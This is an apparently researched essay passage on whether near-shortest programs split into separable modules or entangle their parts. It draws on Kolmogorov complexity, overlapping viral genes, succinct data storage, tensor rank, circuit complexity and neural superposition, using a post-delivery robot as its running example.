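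Chaitin suggests using additivity to find where the world divides into parts. Two things are algorithmically independent if their joint complexity is about the sum of their separate complexities. He adds that the parts of a single living being are certainly not independent. Modules that have to work together are probably more like the organs of one animal than like two animals, so we should expect some mutual information between them, and it is not evidence that they lack boundaries.

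There is an important gap in all this, however. The robot doesn't have to output its map and its route-finder. It has to deliver the post, and some other program might do that without containing either of them. Additivity constrains such a program only as far as the behaviour gives the parts away. Suppose a program of $r$ bits can reconstruct $x$ and $y$ by running any controller with the right behaviour and watching what it does. Then every such controller has length at least

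$$K(x)+K(y)-I(x;y)-r-O(1),$$

because a shorter controller, together with the reconstruction program, would output $x$ and $y$ in fewer bits than $K(x,y)$.

The map of the building is easy to reconstruct from a robot that always takes a shortest route. We can ask it to go from each room to every other room, and two rooms adjoin if the trip between them takes a single move. If the reconstruction program takes 200 bits, every controller that always takes a shortest route has at least about 5,800 bits, including the list of mixed rules. A controller that spreads the map across hundreds of interleaved rules still has to store it.

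The route-finder has no such protection. The robot's trips through one building don't show whether it finds its way by a general search or by a trick that happens to work there, or how it would do in a building it never enters. Apart from repeated conventions, the entanglement claim is therefore about generality that the robot's behaviour never displays. A shorter program can drop that generality, and perhaps the planner with it. How much it can drop depends on how varied the robot's tasks are.

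### Exactly shortest and nearly shortest

Changing the machine can reverse which of two programs is shorter. In an extreme case, we can choose any controller $M$ for the post robot and any universal machine $U$. We then build a new machine that runs $M$ if the first bit of its input is 0, and otherwise runs the remaining bits on $U$. The new machine is universal because it can do anything $U$ can with one extra bit of input. Its shortest program for delivering the post is the single bit 0, which runs $M$, and $M$ could be either the map with its route-finder or the list of mixed rules. This machine is contrived, but nothing in the theory rules it out.

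Claims about near-shortest programs are more robust than claims about the exact shortest one, and more relevant, because no practical search method finds exact minima. They do require a standard for how near is near enough. A common way to prefer short programs is to give each program $p$ the weight $2^{-|p|}$, which is the chance that a series of coin tosses produces it. For self-delimiting programs, these weights add up to at most 1 by Kraft's inequality, so we can treat them as prior probabilities. A modular program that is $b$ bits longer than an entangled rival then has $2^{-b}$ times its weight. With 10 bits of overhead, the ratio is 1 to 1,024. With 60 bits, the length of the wrapper in the toy case, it is about one to a billion billion. So even in a million-bit program, where 60 bits is a negligible share of the length, that overhead is decisive if we compare the two programs one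 against one.

That comparison leaves out how many programs there are of each kind. Nate Soares, in *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead*, proposes measuring the complexity of a function $f$ by adding up the weights of all the programs that compute it:

$$-\log_2\sum_{p\ \text{computes}\ f}2^{-|p|}.$$

On this measure, two 17-bit programs count the same as one 16-bit program. Soares was thinking of arbitrary conventions, such as whether a program that draws a three-dimensional scene puts the zero point at the centre of the room or in one of its corners. Stating the choice makes the code longer, but every choice gives a program of similar length, and he doubts that such choices should count as complexity.

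Interfaces involve many choices like that. In the toy case, suppose the 24-bit header is only a marker, so any 24-bit pattern would work equally well. There are then $2^{24}$ packed programs of 1,660 bits each, and their combined weight equals that of one 1,636-bit program. Summing over them cancels the 24 bits that recorded an arbitrary convention. The 36 bits for the loop remain, so the penalty against a rival without any overhead shrinks from a factor of $2^{60}$ to $2^{36}$.

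But the mixed controller may also gain weight from having many equivalent versions. If it has 40 rules that never apply at the same time, it can list them in any order, and there are about $2^{159}$ orders. In general, if modular programs are $b$ bits longer than entangled ones, they must be more than $2^b$ times as numerous to have the greater total weight. Whether they are depends on the behaviour and the language. Soares's proposal shows that the counts matter but gives no reason to think they favour modules.

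For finite outputs, there is also a limit on how much a large number of long programs can outweigh the shortest one. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* sets out Levin's coding theorem, by which the total weight of all the programs for a string is at most a constant times the weight of the shortest. If that constant is $2^c$, there are at most $2^{d+c}$ programs within $d$ bits of the shortest. After readers pointed out the theorem to Soares, he added a note accepting it. He wrote that if $c$ were 10, a huge cluster of long programs could outweigh the shortest program by at most about a thousand to one.

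The reason is that when many programs are equivalent, a shorter program can exploit the choice among them. If 40 rules can come in any order, their order can encode up to 159 bits of the program's other data, and the rest of the text can shrink by nearly that much, minus the code needed to read the order. So the freedom that allows many equivalent versions of a program also tends to produce a shorter one.

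An agent's policy is not a finite string, though, because it assigns an action to every history the agent might meet, and there may be infinitely many. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* also reports a result by Gács that the constant bound fails for machines that write endless output without erasing it, although a slightly weaker bound holds. Shekhovtsov, Vereshchagin and Zakharov (2023), in *Enumerating Complexity Revisited*, considered programs that never halt and list the members of a set, which could be the history-action pairs that make up a policy. If random input produces a given set with probability $2^{-k}$, they show that its shortest program has at most about $2k$ bits. It can't have many fewer than $k$. The best possible factor is between 1 and 2, but its exact value is unknown. If it were 2, there would be sets for which an enormous number of long programs are together roughly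 $2^k$ times as probable as the shortest, and the structure of the shortest program would be a poor guide to that of a typical one. Policies are a special case and may obey a tighter bound.

In *Toward Interoperability of Minimal Programs*, Wentworth instead looks for ways to combine two near-shortest programs into a third.

### One text for several proteins

The packed programs so far are hypothetical, but the virus øX174, which infects the bacterium *E. coli*, is a physical case of one stretch of text that does several jobs. Its genome has 5,386 nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA, and encodes 11 gene products. A cell translates a gene three letters at a time, so starting one letter later gives a different series of triplets. Gene E lies entirely inside gene D, and the cell reads it in shifted triplets. *A fully decompressed synthetic bacteriophage øX174 genome assembled and archived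 in yeast* (Jaschke, Lieberman and colleagues, 2012) reports that 16.8% of the genome encodes more than one gene, and that two regions encode three genes each.

This text is extremely entangled, because changing one letter in the overlap can alter both proteins. *Origin, Evolution and Stability of Overlapping Genes in Viruses* describes a mathematical model in which overlap strongly reduced the possible changes to the proteins of genes B and D. But the cell's translation machinery acts as the unpacker and makes the proteins of D and E as two separate molecules. The D protein is a scaffold on which new virus shells assemble, and the E protein breaks open the host. The overlap in the text therefore doesn't join the proteins in the cell, though they have nothing as tidy as a programmer's interface.

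Jaschke and colleagues tested whether the virus needed the overlaps by copying the overlapping genes and laying them end to end. They then changed 22 single letters so that the gene starts left inside neighbouring genes would not produce a second supply of the same proteins. The fully separated design had 6,302 nucleotides, 17% more than the natural genome.

That design was too long to test directly, because the virus's shell can hold only a few per cent more DNA than usual without impairing the virus. The team cut 916 nucleotides out of gene F, which encodes the shell's main protein, to bring the genome back to 5,386 nucleotides. They gave the host bacteria a working copy of gene F whose activity they could control with a sugar. In bacteria without that copy, the separated virus did not grow. With the gene fully active, the virus cleared patches 4.1 millimetres across in a layer of bacteria,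 compared with 4.4 millimetres for the natural virus in the same hosts. With the gene active at a low level, the patches measured 0.6 millimetres. Jaschke and colleagues concluded that separating the genes had lost no essential information. However, the virus they tested relied on its host for one of its genes, and the complete 6,302-nucleotide genome might well not fit in its own shell.

Later measurements in Wright (2020), *Molecular characterization of the model bacteriophage ΦX174*, showed that the virus with separated genes had fewer offspring, attached less well to bacteria, and had shells less stable to heat, although it burst its hosts at the normal time. Infected cells made too little of proteins B and C. *Genome Modularization Reveals Overlapped Gene Topology Is Necessary for Efficient Viral Reproduction* (Wright, Ruan and colleagues, 2020), from the same group, concludes that the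 virus needs overlapping genes to reproduce efficiently. But the separation itself may not be the cause. Hill, Ingle and Wilke (2024), in *A computational model for bacteriophage ϕX174 gene expression*, simulated the rearranged genome and found that the new gene order alone hardly changed the amounts of protein. Adjusting the signals that start and stop the copying of genes did not reproduce the measured pattern either, so something else in the redesign must have disturbed the virus. A stretch of DNA can affect how much protein a cell makes as well as which protein, so rewriting it can accidentally change the amount.

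It is also uncertain whether pressure for a short genome created the overlaps. Chirico, Vianelli and Belshaw (2010), in *Why genes overlap in viruses*, found that among viruses with the same kind of rigid, roughly spherical shell as øX174, shorter genomes have proportionally more overlap, and they attributed this to the limited room inside the shell. *Gene overlapping and size constraints in the viral world* disputes this explanation on the grounds that viruses with other kinds of shell show the same pattern and that many rigid shells are partly empty. It suggests that overlaps are instead a convenient way for new genes to arise. The natural genome is shorter than the separated one under either explanation, but øX174 would be an example of what selection for brevity produces only if the first is correct.

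The shortest description of two unrelated things is about as long as their separate descriptions combined, but one stretch of DNA can still encode two unrelated proteins because many different sequences make a working version of the same protein. Three nucleotides can carry 6 bits, since each is one of four letters. They encode one amino acid, the unit of a protein, which is one of 20 and carries at most about 4.3 bits. Two arbitrary proteins that overlapped along their whole length would need about 8.6 bits for every 6 available, so at least one has to be chosen to fit the other. Opuu, Silvert and Simonson (2017), in *Computational design of fully overlapping coding schemes for protein pairs and triplets*, searched for close relatives of 250,000 pairs of protein segments that could share one stretch of DNA, and found them for 16% of the pairs. They designed these sequences on a computer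 and judged them by their similarity to natural proteins.

The chain rule sets a minimum for two specific objects, but a program's parts seldom have to be specific ones. The post robot could use many different route-finders and many ways of storing the map. The shortest program can use whichever pair has the most in common, even if neither is the shortest of its kind. For example, it might list the corridors in the exact order the search uses them and omit the lookup code. The texts of the map and the search would then depend closely on each other, and fewer versions of each would work. The two could still run as separate routines, with one corridor at a time passing between them.

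## When separate parts are cheaper to store or compute together

By the chain rule, two things that share no information need about as many bits together as they do apart. Yet people regularly save resources by storing or computing unrelated things together, and some of these savings depend on mixing the parts until no boundary between them remains. Whether this supports the argument for entanglement depends on which resource the mixing saves.

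### Packing choices into shared bits

Suppose the post robot's program lists a turn for each of five junctions, and each turn is left, straight or right. One bit can distinguish only two options, so each turn stored separately takes two bits, and all five take 10 bits. But there are only $3^5=243$ possible lists, so the whole list fits in one byte, which has 8 bits and can take 256 values.

To encode a list, write 0 for left, 1 for straight and 2 for right, and read the five digits as a number in base 3. Straight, straight, right, left, straight becomes

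$$1\cdot 81+1\cdot 27+2\cdot 9+0\cdot 3+1=127,$$

which is 01111111 in binary. To decode it, divide by 3 repeatedly and keep the remainders. Dividing 127 by 3 gives 42 and leaves 1. Then 42 gives 14 and leaves 0, 14 gives 4 and leaves 2, 4 gives 1 and leaves 1, and 1 gives 0 and leaves 1. The remainders 1, 0, 2, 1, 1 are the turns from the last junction back to the first.

If the last turn changes from straight to right, the number becomes 128, or 10000000 in binary, so all eight bits change. In the 10-bit list, the same edit changes only the last two bits. No bit of the byte belongs to a particular junction, so the packed list is entangled in text.

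The saving comes entirely from rounding. A choice among three equally likely options carries $\log_2 3$, or about 1.585 bits. Separate storage rounds this up to 2 every time, while the packed list rounds the total up once, from 7.92 bits to 8. Rounding wastes less than one bit per part, however long the part is, so packing 16 large modules together would save fewer than 16 bits. Packing helps only when there are many tiny parts, because the program needs extra code to unpack them. If that code takes 60 bits and each group of five turns saves 2, the packed version is shorter only with more than 30 groups.

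A Huffman code, which gives common symbols shorter strings of bits, also has to use a whole number of bits for each symbol. For three equally common turns it might use 0, 10 and 11, an average of 1.67 bits. The waste is much worse when one option is far more common than the others. A yes-or-no entry that is "no" 99% of the time carries about 0.08 bits of information, but a Huffman code for single entries must use at least one bit for it. A thousand such entries take 1,000 bits, although they carry only about 81.

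Arithmetic coding gets close to 81 by encoding the whole sequence as one number. Dodis, Pǎtraşcu and Thorup (2010) explain in *Changing Base without Losing Space* that the encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it into one piece per possible symbol, whose length equals the symbol's probability. It moves into the piece for the first symbol, divides that piece in the same proportions for the second, and so on. It then outputs the shortest binary number inside the final interval. On average, the output is longer than the information in the sequence by at most a constant number of bits, however long the sequence is.

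This number has no boundaries between symbols. If left, straight and right are equally likely, going straight always selects the middle third of the interval, so the interval stays centred on ½. The first bit of the output is 0 for a number below ½ and 1 for a number above it. If the robot goes straight at 999 junctions and then turns, the first bit depends on whether it turns left or right at the thousandth. Practical encoders count the bits they can't yet determine and write them out together once they can.

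### Reading one part alone

If the post robot is at the fourth junction, it needs only the fourth turn. It can read just those two bits from the 10-bit list, but with the byte it has to do arithmetic on the whole number. That arithmetic is trivial for five turns, but if a vector of a million decimal digits were packed as one huge number, reading one digit would require decoding the whole number.

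An obvious compromise is to pack the turns in small groups, such as five to a byte. Looking up a turn then means reading one byte and doing a couple of divisions, but each group still wastes a little under a tenth of a bit. For a long time, every known method with fast access wasted some space, and the waste grew with the length of the vector. Dodis and colleagues list a series of improvements that reduced the waste without eliminating it, and say one might have conjectured that some trade-off between space and access time was unavoidable.

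A vector of $n$ symbols from an alphabet of size $\Sigma$ can be stored in $\lceil n\log_2\Sigma\rceil$ bits, the fewest possible, in a form that lets a program read or change any symbol in a number of steps that doesn't grow with $n$. A million decimal digits take 4,000,000 bits when stored separately at four bits each, but only 3,321,929 bits when stored together in this form.

Their method is easiest to see in a simpler code from the same paper. Suppose a file consists of 5-bit blocks and the reader must be able to tell where it ends. Each block then has 33 possible values, 32 for data and one for "end". Adding a one-bit flag to every block would make each block six bits long, so three data blocks and an end symbol would take 24 bits.

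Dodis and colleagues give an example with the blocks 5, 7 and 31, followed by an end symbol, which they write as 32. They combine the first pair into $7\cdot 33+5=236$ and divide by 32, which gives a quotient of 7 and a remainder of 12. The remainder fits exactly into 5 bits, and the quotient is always below 36. They combine the second pair into $32\cdot 33+31=1087$ and divide by 28, which gives a quotient of 38 and a remainder of 23. The 7 has 36 possible values and the 23 has 28, so together they have $36\cdot 28=1008$, just under the 1,024 values that 10 bits can represent. They combine these two numbers into $23\cdot 36+7=835$. The final 38 has 40 possible values and takes 6 bits.

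The total is $5+10+6=21$ bits. No code could guarantee fewer, because $33^4$ is larger than $2^{20}$. (Their version pads the ending to fill whole blocks.) The number 835 holds part of the first pair and part of the second, so we can't cut the file between the pairs. But we need only 12 and 835 to recover the first pair. Dividing 835 by 36 leaves a remainder of 7, and $7\cdot 32+12=236$, which decodes to 5 and 7. In a long file, reading any block requires only four neighbouring blocks of the code, and changing a block affects only four blocks of the code.

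The end symbol is a convention for marking a boundary, so this is a large reduction in interface overhead. With 32-bit blocks, a flag on every block would lengthen the file by 3.1%, while the packed code lengthens it by about 0.002%.

For symbols of any kind, the encoder carries a leftover number from one step to the next, like the 7 in the example. Writing the leftover alone would waste part of a bit, so the encoder splits the next group of symbols into two numbers. One fills the remaining space almost exactly, and the other becomes the new leftover. When each group has about $n^2$ possible values, each step wastes only about $1/n$ of a bit. Dodis and colleagues arrange the groups in a tree so that a reader needs only about $\log n$ stored constants to navigate it. Pătraşcu wrote in a blog post, *Representing a vector* (2010), that the result might never have a practical application, though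 it was hard to imagine a more fundamental problem.

### Where dense storage does slow access down

The result doesn't extend to every question about the stored data. Suppose a row of a million bits marks which rooms are expecting post, and the robot often needs to know how many of the first $k$ rooms are expecting some. Computer scientists call this prefix sum a rank query. Storing the total after every room would take about 20 million extra bits. Storing it after every thousandth room takes only about 20,000, but the robot may then have to count through up to 999 more bits.

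Better arrangements exist, but they can't remove the trade-off. Pătraşcu (2009), in *A Lower Bound for Succinct Rank Queries*, considered a machine that reads memory in words of $w$ bits, with $w$ at least $\log_2 n$. He showed that if it answers rank queries in $t$ reads, the data must take at least

$$n+\frac{n}{w^{O(t)}}$$

bits. Every further read allows the extra space to shrink by some power of $w$, but for a fixed number of reads it has to keep growing with $n$. A method that Pătraşcu had published in 2008 essentially achieves this bound. Dodis and colleagues report a lower bound of the same form by Pătraşcu and Viola, and contrast it with their own result for single symbols.

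The difference probably arises because a symbol's information can stay within a few neighbouring words, even if other symbols share those words, while a running total depends on everything before it. Finding a running total quickly therefore requires doing some of the work in advance and storing the result.

The boundary between the two kinds of problem has continued to move. *Optimal Static Dictionary with Worst-Case Constant Query Time* (2024) uses the 2010 base conversion in a structure for looking up keys. Dodis and colleagues had called this lookup problem perhaps the most important one left in the field, and had noted that a locally readable version of arithmetic coding for symbols of unequal frequency would solve it immediately. *Dynamic Entropy-Encoded Arrays in O(1) Time with Nearly Optimal Space* (2026) describes arrays of such symbols that support constant-time operations and use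 nearly optimal space with high probability.

The choice of unit matters even for the vector. Dodis and colleagues count a whole word as one read. Viola showed that if each bit counts as a read instead, a vector whose entries can each be read in $t$ reads must waste at least $n/2^{O(t)}$ bits. The method of Dodis and colleagues matches this bound.

The post robot's modules could therefore run separately even if their data were densely packed together. The map and the route-finder could keep their tables in one packed vector with no boundary between the entries, and each could still fetch its own entries quickly. A module that needed running totals over the vector would either get them more slowly or need more space.

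### One matrix and two vectors

Mixing can also save steps while a program runs. Multiplying a 2×2 matrix with entries $a_{11},a_{12},a_{21},a_{22}$ by the vector $(b_{11},b_{21})$ gives two numbers, $a_{11}b_{11}+a_{12}b_{21}$ and $a_{21}b_{11}+a_{22}b_{21}$, and takes four multiplications. Multiplying it by a second vector $(b_{12},b_{22})$ takes four more. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do both with seven multiplications in total. *Tensor rank of the direct sum of two copies* (Rupniewski, 2022) lists the seven products, which appear below with values for the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and the vectors (5, 7) and (6, 8).

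| Name | Product | Vectors it uses | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $(a_{11}+a_{22})(b_{11}+b_{22})$ | both | 65 |
| II | $(a_{21}+a_{22})\,b_{11}$ | first | 35 |
| III | $a_{11}(b_{12}-b_{22})$ | second | −2 |
| IV | $a_{22}(b_{21}-b_{11})$ | first | 8 |
| V | $(a_{11}+a_{12})\,b_{22}$ | second | 24 |
| VI | $(a_{21}-a_{11})(b_{11}+b_{12})$ | both | 22 |
| VII | $(a_{12}-a_{22})(b_{21}+b_{22})$ | both | −30 |

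The answers for the first vector are

$$c_{11}=\text{I}+\text{IV}-\text{V}+\text{VII}=19,\qquad c_{21}=\text{II}+\text{IV}=43,$$

and those for the second are

$$c_{12}=\text{III}+\text{V}=22,\qquad c_{22}=\text{I}-\text{II}+\text{III}+\text{VI}=50.$$

Products I, VI and VII mix both vectors. The formula for $c_{11}$ includes V, which contains nothing from the first vector, to cancel terms that the second vector contributed to I and VII. So this calculation is entangled in operation, because there is no narrow channel where we could separate the work on the two vectors.

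The saving depends on the two tasks sharing a matrix. If each vector had its own matrix, a theorem by JaJa and Takche that Rupniewski cites implies that no method could use fewer than eight multiplications. The eight ordinary products are all different, so the saving doesn't come from computing one of them once and using it twice, as it would with an outlined routine.

Strassen's method increases the number of additions and subtractions from 4 to 18. It is useful when multiplications take much more computation than additions, as they do when each entry is itself a large matrix. Applied at ten successive levels, it multiplies two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices using $7^{10}$, or about 282 million, multiplications of numbers instead of about 1.07 billion.

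### Tasks that share nothing

In 1973 Strassen asked whether mixing two tasks that have no inputs in common could ever save multiplications. The question covers all tasks whose answers are weighted sums of products $a_ib_j$, with one factor from each of two lists. We can record such a task in a three-dimensional array, or tensor, whose entry $T(i,j,k)$ is the coefficient of $a_ib_j$ in the $k$th answer. A method with one multiplication can multiply any weighted sum of the $a$'s by any weighted sum of the $b$'s and add the result to the answers with any weights, so its array has the form $x_iy_jz_k$. The rank of $T$ is the smallest number of such arrays that add up to $T$, which is also the smallest number of multiplications needed for the task.

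We can combine two unrelated tasks by placing their arrays in opposite corners of a larger array and filling the rest with zeros. In two dimensions, this gives a block matrix whose rank is always the sum of the two blocks' ranks. Strassen conjectured that the same holds in three dimensions. Feig and Winograd later asked a stronger question, whether every optimal method for the pair must do each task separately. This is very close to the question about agents.

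*A counterexample to Strassen's direct sum conjecture* (Shitov, 2017) shows that over every infinite field (a number system with division, such as the rational, real or complex numbers), there are two tasks that share no variables but take fewer multiplications together than the total they take separately. Any method that achieves this saving must mix the two tasks.

Shitov's proof begins with an array of side $2n$ made from about $0.34n^2$ multiplications with generic coefficients, each of which mixes the first and second halves of every list. Two opposite corners of this array each have side $n$. Each corner can have $n^3$ independent entries, and a multiplication supplies only $3n$ numbers, so each corner needs about $n^2/3$ multiplications. Computing the corners separately would therefore take about $0.67n^2$ multiplications, although about $0.34n^2$ are enough to produce the entire array.

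That isn't yet a counterexample, because the array also has entries outside the two corners, and these connect the tasks. So Shitov adds many simple extra parts to each corner task. These add the same number of multiplications to both sides of the comparison, and they let a method cancel the unwanted entries without further multiplications. He proves that the corners still need many multiplications even when each can use such cancellation separately. The enlarged tasks share no variables, and computing them together still takes fewer multiplications than computing them separately.

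The proof shows that such tasks exist without giving an example. Shitov expected the proof to work for sufficiently large finite fields too, and thought the conjecture was false over every field. Rupniewski describes the counterexamples as known to exist only for very large arrays. Arnold Schönhage had shown decades earlier that additivity fails for methods that only need to get arbitrarily close to the right answer.

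Recent results show that savings require fairly large tasks and that some kinds of structure exclude them. Li (2026), in *Upper Bounds on the Strassen CP Rank Gap and Symmetric Rank Gap*, notes that Shitov's construction implies savings of unlimited size, but proves that over the real and complex numbers there is no saving if either task needs at most eight multiplications. If the smaller task needs nine, the saving is at most one multiplication. *Rank and Border Rank Additivity of Complex Tensors with a Hankel Summand* (2026) rules out savings whenever one of the arrays is a complex Hankel tensor, in which each entry depends only on the sum of its indices.

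For matrix multiplication itself, nobody knows whether unrelated products can save anything. Rupniewski proved that two independent products of 2×2 matrices need 14 multiplications, exactly twice Strassen's seven. For larger matrices, Solomonik and Bläser (2026), in *Simultaneous Matrix Multiplication by Tensor Contraction Aggregation*, recall an older trick by Victor Pan. To compute the products $AB$ and $CD$ together, Pan adds an entry of $A$ to an entry of $C$, adds an entry of $B$ to an entry of $D$, and multiplies the two sums. For each choice of $i$, $j$ and $k$, this gives

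$$(a_{ij}+c_{jk})\,(b_{jk}+d_{ki}),$$

which goes into two answers, entry $(i,k)$ of $AB$ and entry $(j,i)$ of $CD$. The term $a_{ij}b_{jk}$ belongs in the first and $c_{jk}d_{ki}$ in the second. The other six contributions are unwanted, such as $a_{ij}b_{jk}$ in the answer for $CD$. In that one, the index $k$ appears only in $b$, so we can add up the $b$'s first and remove all the terms for a given $i$ and $j$ with one multiplication. All the corrections together take $3n^2$, for a total of $n^3+3n^2$ instead of the usual $2n^3$.

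For two products of 16×16 matrices, Pan's trick takes 4,864 multiplications instead of 8,192. But two separate runs of Strassen's method need only 4,802, so the trick doesn't show that computing products together beats the best separate methods. Solomonik and Bläser add constructions that compare better with separate methods. One computes 14 independent products of 343×343 matrices together, and 14 runs of LITA, a faster single-product method, would take 1.029 times as many multiplications. With 105 products of 14,641×14,641 matrices, the factor is 1.44. These figures compare known methods, so a better way to compute one product could eliminate the advantage.

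### One function on many inputs

Boolean circuits give a much larger saving than this. A gate takes two bits and outputs one, and a circuit connects gates without loops. Shannon showed that most functions of $n$ bits need about $2^n/n$ gates, and Lupanov showed that about that many are enough for every function (Beame and Sabharwal, 2004, *Circuit Complexity and the Polytime Hierarchy*). For 20 input bits, that is about 52,000 gates.

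A circuit that applies such a function to two separate inputs needs only slightly more gates than a circuit for one, not twice as many. *Quantum Mass Production Theorems* (2022) describes a theorem by Uhlig, which shows that a circuit can evaluate any function on several separate inputs with about as many gates as the hardest functions need for one. The leading constant in the number of gates doesn't increase with the number of evaluations.

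The construction for two copies depends on a neat rearrangement. Split the function $f$ according to the first two bits of its input, which gives four smaller functions $f_0,f_1,f_2,f_3$ of the remaining bits. The circuit doesn't contain these directly. Instead it contains five others,

$$g_0=f_0,\quad g_1=f_0\oplus f_1,\quad g_2=f_1\oplus f_2,\quad g_3=f_2\oplus f_3,\quad g_4=f_3,$$

where $\oplus$ gives 1 when its two inputs differ. There are now two ways to recover each piece of $f$. For example, $f_1$ is $g_0\oplus g_1$, and it is also $g_2\oplus g_3\oplus g_4$.

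If one input needs $f_1$ and the other needs $f_2$, the circuit can compute $f_1$ as $g_0\oplus g_1$ and $f_2$ as $g_3\oplus g_4$, so no $g$ has to handle both inputs. This works for any pair, because the input with the lower-numbered piece can use the $g$'s at the beginning of the list and the other input can use those at the end. Five quarter-sized circuits are therefore enough, while two ordinary copies of $f$ would contain eight. Splitting on ten bits instead of two requires 1,025 circuits, each about a thousandth of the size of the circuit for $f$, so for large $n$ the second copy adds about 0.1% to the circuit's size, apart from the gates that direct the inputs.

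*The Sample Complexity of Smooth Boosting* (2024) describes such copies as free because even a single copy of the hardest functions needs on the order of $2^n/n$ gates. Uhlig's comparison is with that worst case, so it doesn't imply a saving for easy functions, and some clearly have none. For example, testing whether the number of ones among $n$ bits is odd takes $n-1$ gates. If a circuit with $g$ gates does this for $r$ separate inputs, all $rn$ input bits, and every gate except the $r$ that give the answers, must feed into some gate. Each gate accepts at most two wires, so $2g\ge rn+g-r$. Therefore $g\ge r(n-1)$, which is the number of gates that $r$ separate circuits would use.

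The number of input bits an algorithm must examine also adds up across separate inputs. *Direct Product Theorems for Randomized Query Complexity* (Ben-David, 2025) shows this for algorithms that may make random choices. Answering the same yes-or-no question about $n$ separate inputs requires examining on the order of $n$ times as many bits as answering it about one, even if the algorithm has to get all $n$ answers right only as often as $n$ independent attempts would. Looking at one input reveals nothing about the others, so working on them together can't help much.

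### Why program length is different

None of these savings contradicts the near-additivity of shortest program length. The packed turns are the easiest case to reconcile, because the chain rule allows a constant error each time it joins two parts. That error is negligible when joining two long programs, but over a million three-way choices joined one at a time, it can add up to a million times the constant, which more than covers the 415,000 bits that rounding would waste. A shortest program can therefore pack its small choices together, but it would gain little by packing large modules.

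A program that performs fewer multiplications isn't necessarily shorter. A short program for the matrix and its two vectors can use a loop that runs a single multiplication instruction eight times. Strassen's method needs only seven multiplications, but its program has to specify seven different products and how to combine them. For a problem this small, a length cap would probably favour the loop, even though it does more multiplications. Likewise, a program for two of Shitov's tasks can contain a separate method for each and run one after the other. It will do more multiplications than necessary, but joining the two methods adds only a constant to its length. Shitov's theorem gives no reason to think that the mixed method is shorter to write down.

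The number of gates is more closely related to length, because a circuit's description has to specify where each gate gets its inputs. Describing a circuit with $g$ gates takes on the order of $g\log_2 g$ bits, so a circuit for two functions needs enough gates for its description to hold the information in both. Shannon's counting argument, applied to pairs, shows that most pairs of different functions need about $2\cdot 2^n/n$ gates, twice as many as a typical single function. Uhlig's saving is possible because ten copies of a function contain no more information than one copy.

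A program can exploit the same fact without mixing anything, by storing the function once and calling it ten times. The extra calls take only a few bits, or none if they come from a loop. A circuit can't do this, because each gate produces only one value per run, so Uhlig's construction has to interleave the copies to get a similar saving. If the post robot's controller had to be a circuit with as few gates as possible, it might therefore plan several routes at once by mixing partial planners together, whereas a controller written as the shortest possible program could run one planner several times.

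## Neural networks that run many circuits on the same neurons

A neural network has the same limitation as a circuit, because each neuron produces only one number per run. A neuron multiplies each input by a number called a weight and adds up the results. Many networks then apply a function called ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Training adjusts the weights and a few constants, which together are the network's parameters. If a network has more to compute than it has neurons, some neurons must take part in several computations. Trained networks that mix functions in this way can look like good evidence for the argument for entanglement. How good the evidence is depends on what the mixing saves and on whether the functions are still separable in some other way.

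### More features than neurons

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as whether a door is locked. The simplest arrangement gives each feature its own neuron. More generally, the outputs of $n$ neurons form a vector in $n$-dimensional space, and a feature can have any direction in that space. The network signals a feature by adding a vector in its direction to the outputs, and reads it by taking the dot product of the outputs with that vector.

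Suppose the post robot has two neurons and three facts to remember: a door is locked, a lift is broken, and a corridor is wet. It can give each fact an arrow of length 1 in a plane, with the arrows 120 degrees apart. It stores the sum of the arrows for the facts that hold, and reads each fact by taking the dot product of that sum with the fact's arrow. The dot product of an arrow with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −½. If only the door is locked, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½, and ReLU turns the negative ones into zero, which gives the right answer. If the lift is also broken, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, so the pattern is still right but half as strong. If all three facts hold, the arrows cancel and every reading is zero, as if none of them held.

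Superposition is the use of overlapping directions to carry more features or circuits than there are neurons. It depends on sparsity, meaning that only a few features are active at once. In $n$ dimensions, at most $n$ directions can be exactly perpendicular, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. Two random directions typically have a dot product of about $1/\sqrt n$, so the interference from $k$ other active features adds up to about $\sqrt{k/n}$. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, ten active features produce interference of about 0.1, which is easy to tell apart from a signal of 1, but a thousand would produce interference as large as the signal.

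In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small trained networks. They trained a network to compress a list of features into a layer with fewer neurons than features, then reconstruct the list. They also built a model that took absolute values, to show that a network can compute on features in superposition as well as store them. Later work focused on computation, which has a much lower capacity than storage.

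### Computing with overlapping features

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) considers a network that takes $m$ yes-or-no features and computes the logical AND of every pair, meaning whether both features are active. One neuron can compute a single AND by adding the two features, subtracting 1 and applying ReLU. With 1,000 features, this method needs 499,500 neurons, one for each pair.

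Their alternative connects each neuron to a random subset of the features. The neuron sums the features in its subset, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, so it responds only if at least two of them are active. The average of the neurons whose subsets contain both $a$ and $b$ indicates whether both features are active. If $a$ and $b$ are the only active features, all these neurons output 1. If $a$ is active along with an unrelated feature $c$, only the few whose subsets also contain $c$ respond, so the average stays close to zero.

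If each feature arrives on its own input line, the number of neurons grows only as a power of $\log m$. If the features arrive in superposition, the network needs more neurons. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the paper's abstract gives a count of about $m^{2/3}$, while its theorem gives about $\sqrt m$. Both are far below the number of pairs.

In a deep network, small errors from one layer enter the next and can grow exponentially. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate layers that compute with layers that clean up errors. A network of width $d$ can then emulate a logic circuit of width about $d^{1.5}$ if only a few of the circuit's values are 1 at any stage.

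They also proved that, for every pair, some weighted sum of the outputs of a sufficiently wide layer with random weights gives the AND. This is true without any training, and even if no later layer uses the result. Being able to read a feature from a network's neurons is therefore weak evidence that the network has a part devoted to that feature.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, studied a task that requires more specific information. The network has to compute a particular list of $m'$ ANDs, with its inputs and outputs both in superposition. Their results give neurons and parameters separately, up to constant factors:

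| | Neurons | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Enough, by an explicit construction | $\sqrt{m'}\,\log m'$ | $m'\log^2 m'$ |
| Necessary, by a lower bound | $\sqrt{m'\log m'}$ | $m'\log m'$ |

The construction assigns each output a random set of neurons, called its code, and sends both of that output's inputs to those neurons. Each parameter needs only a constant number of bits on average. Features that take part in many ANDs cause more interference, so the full construction handles them with separate techniques.

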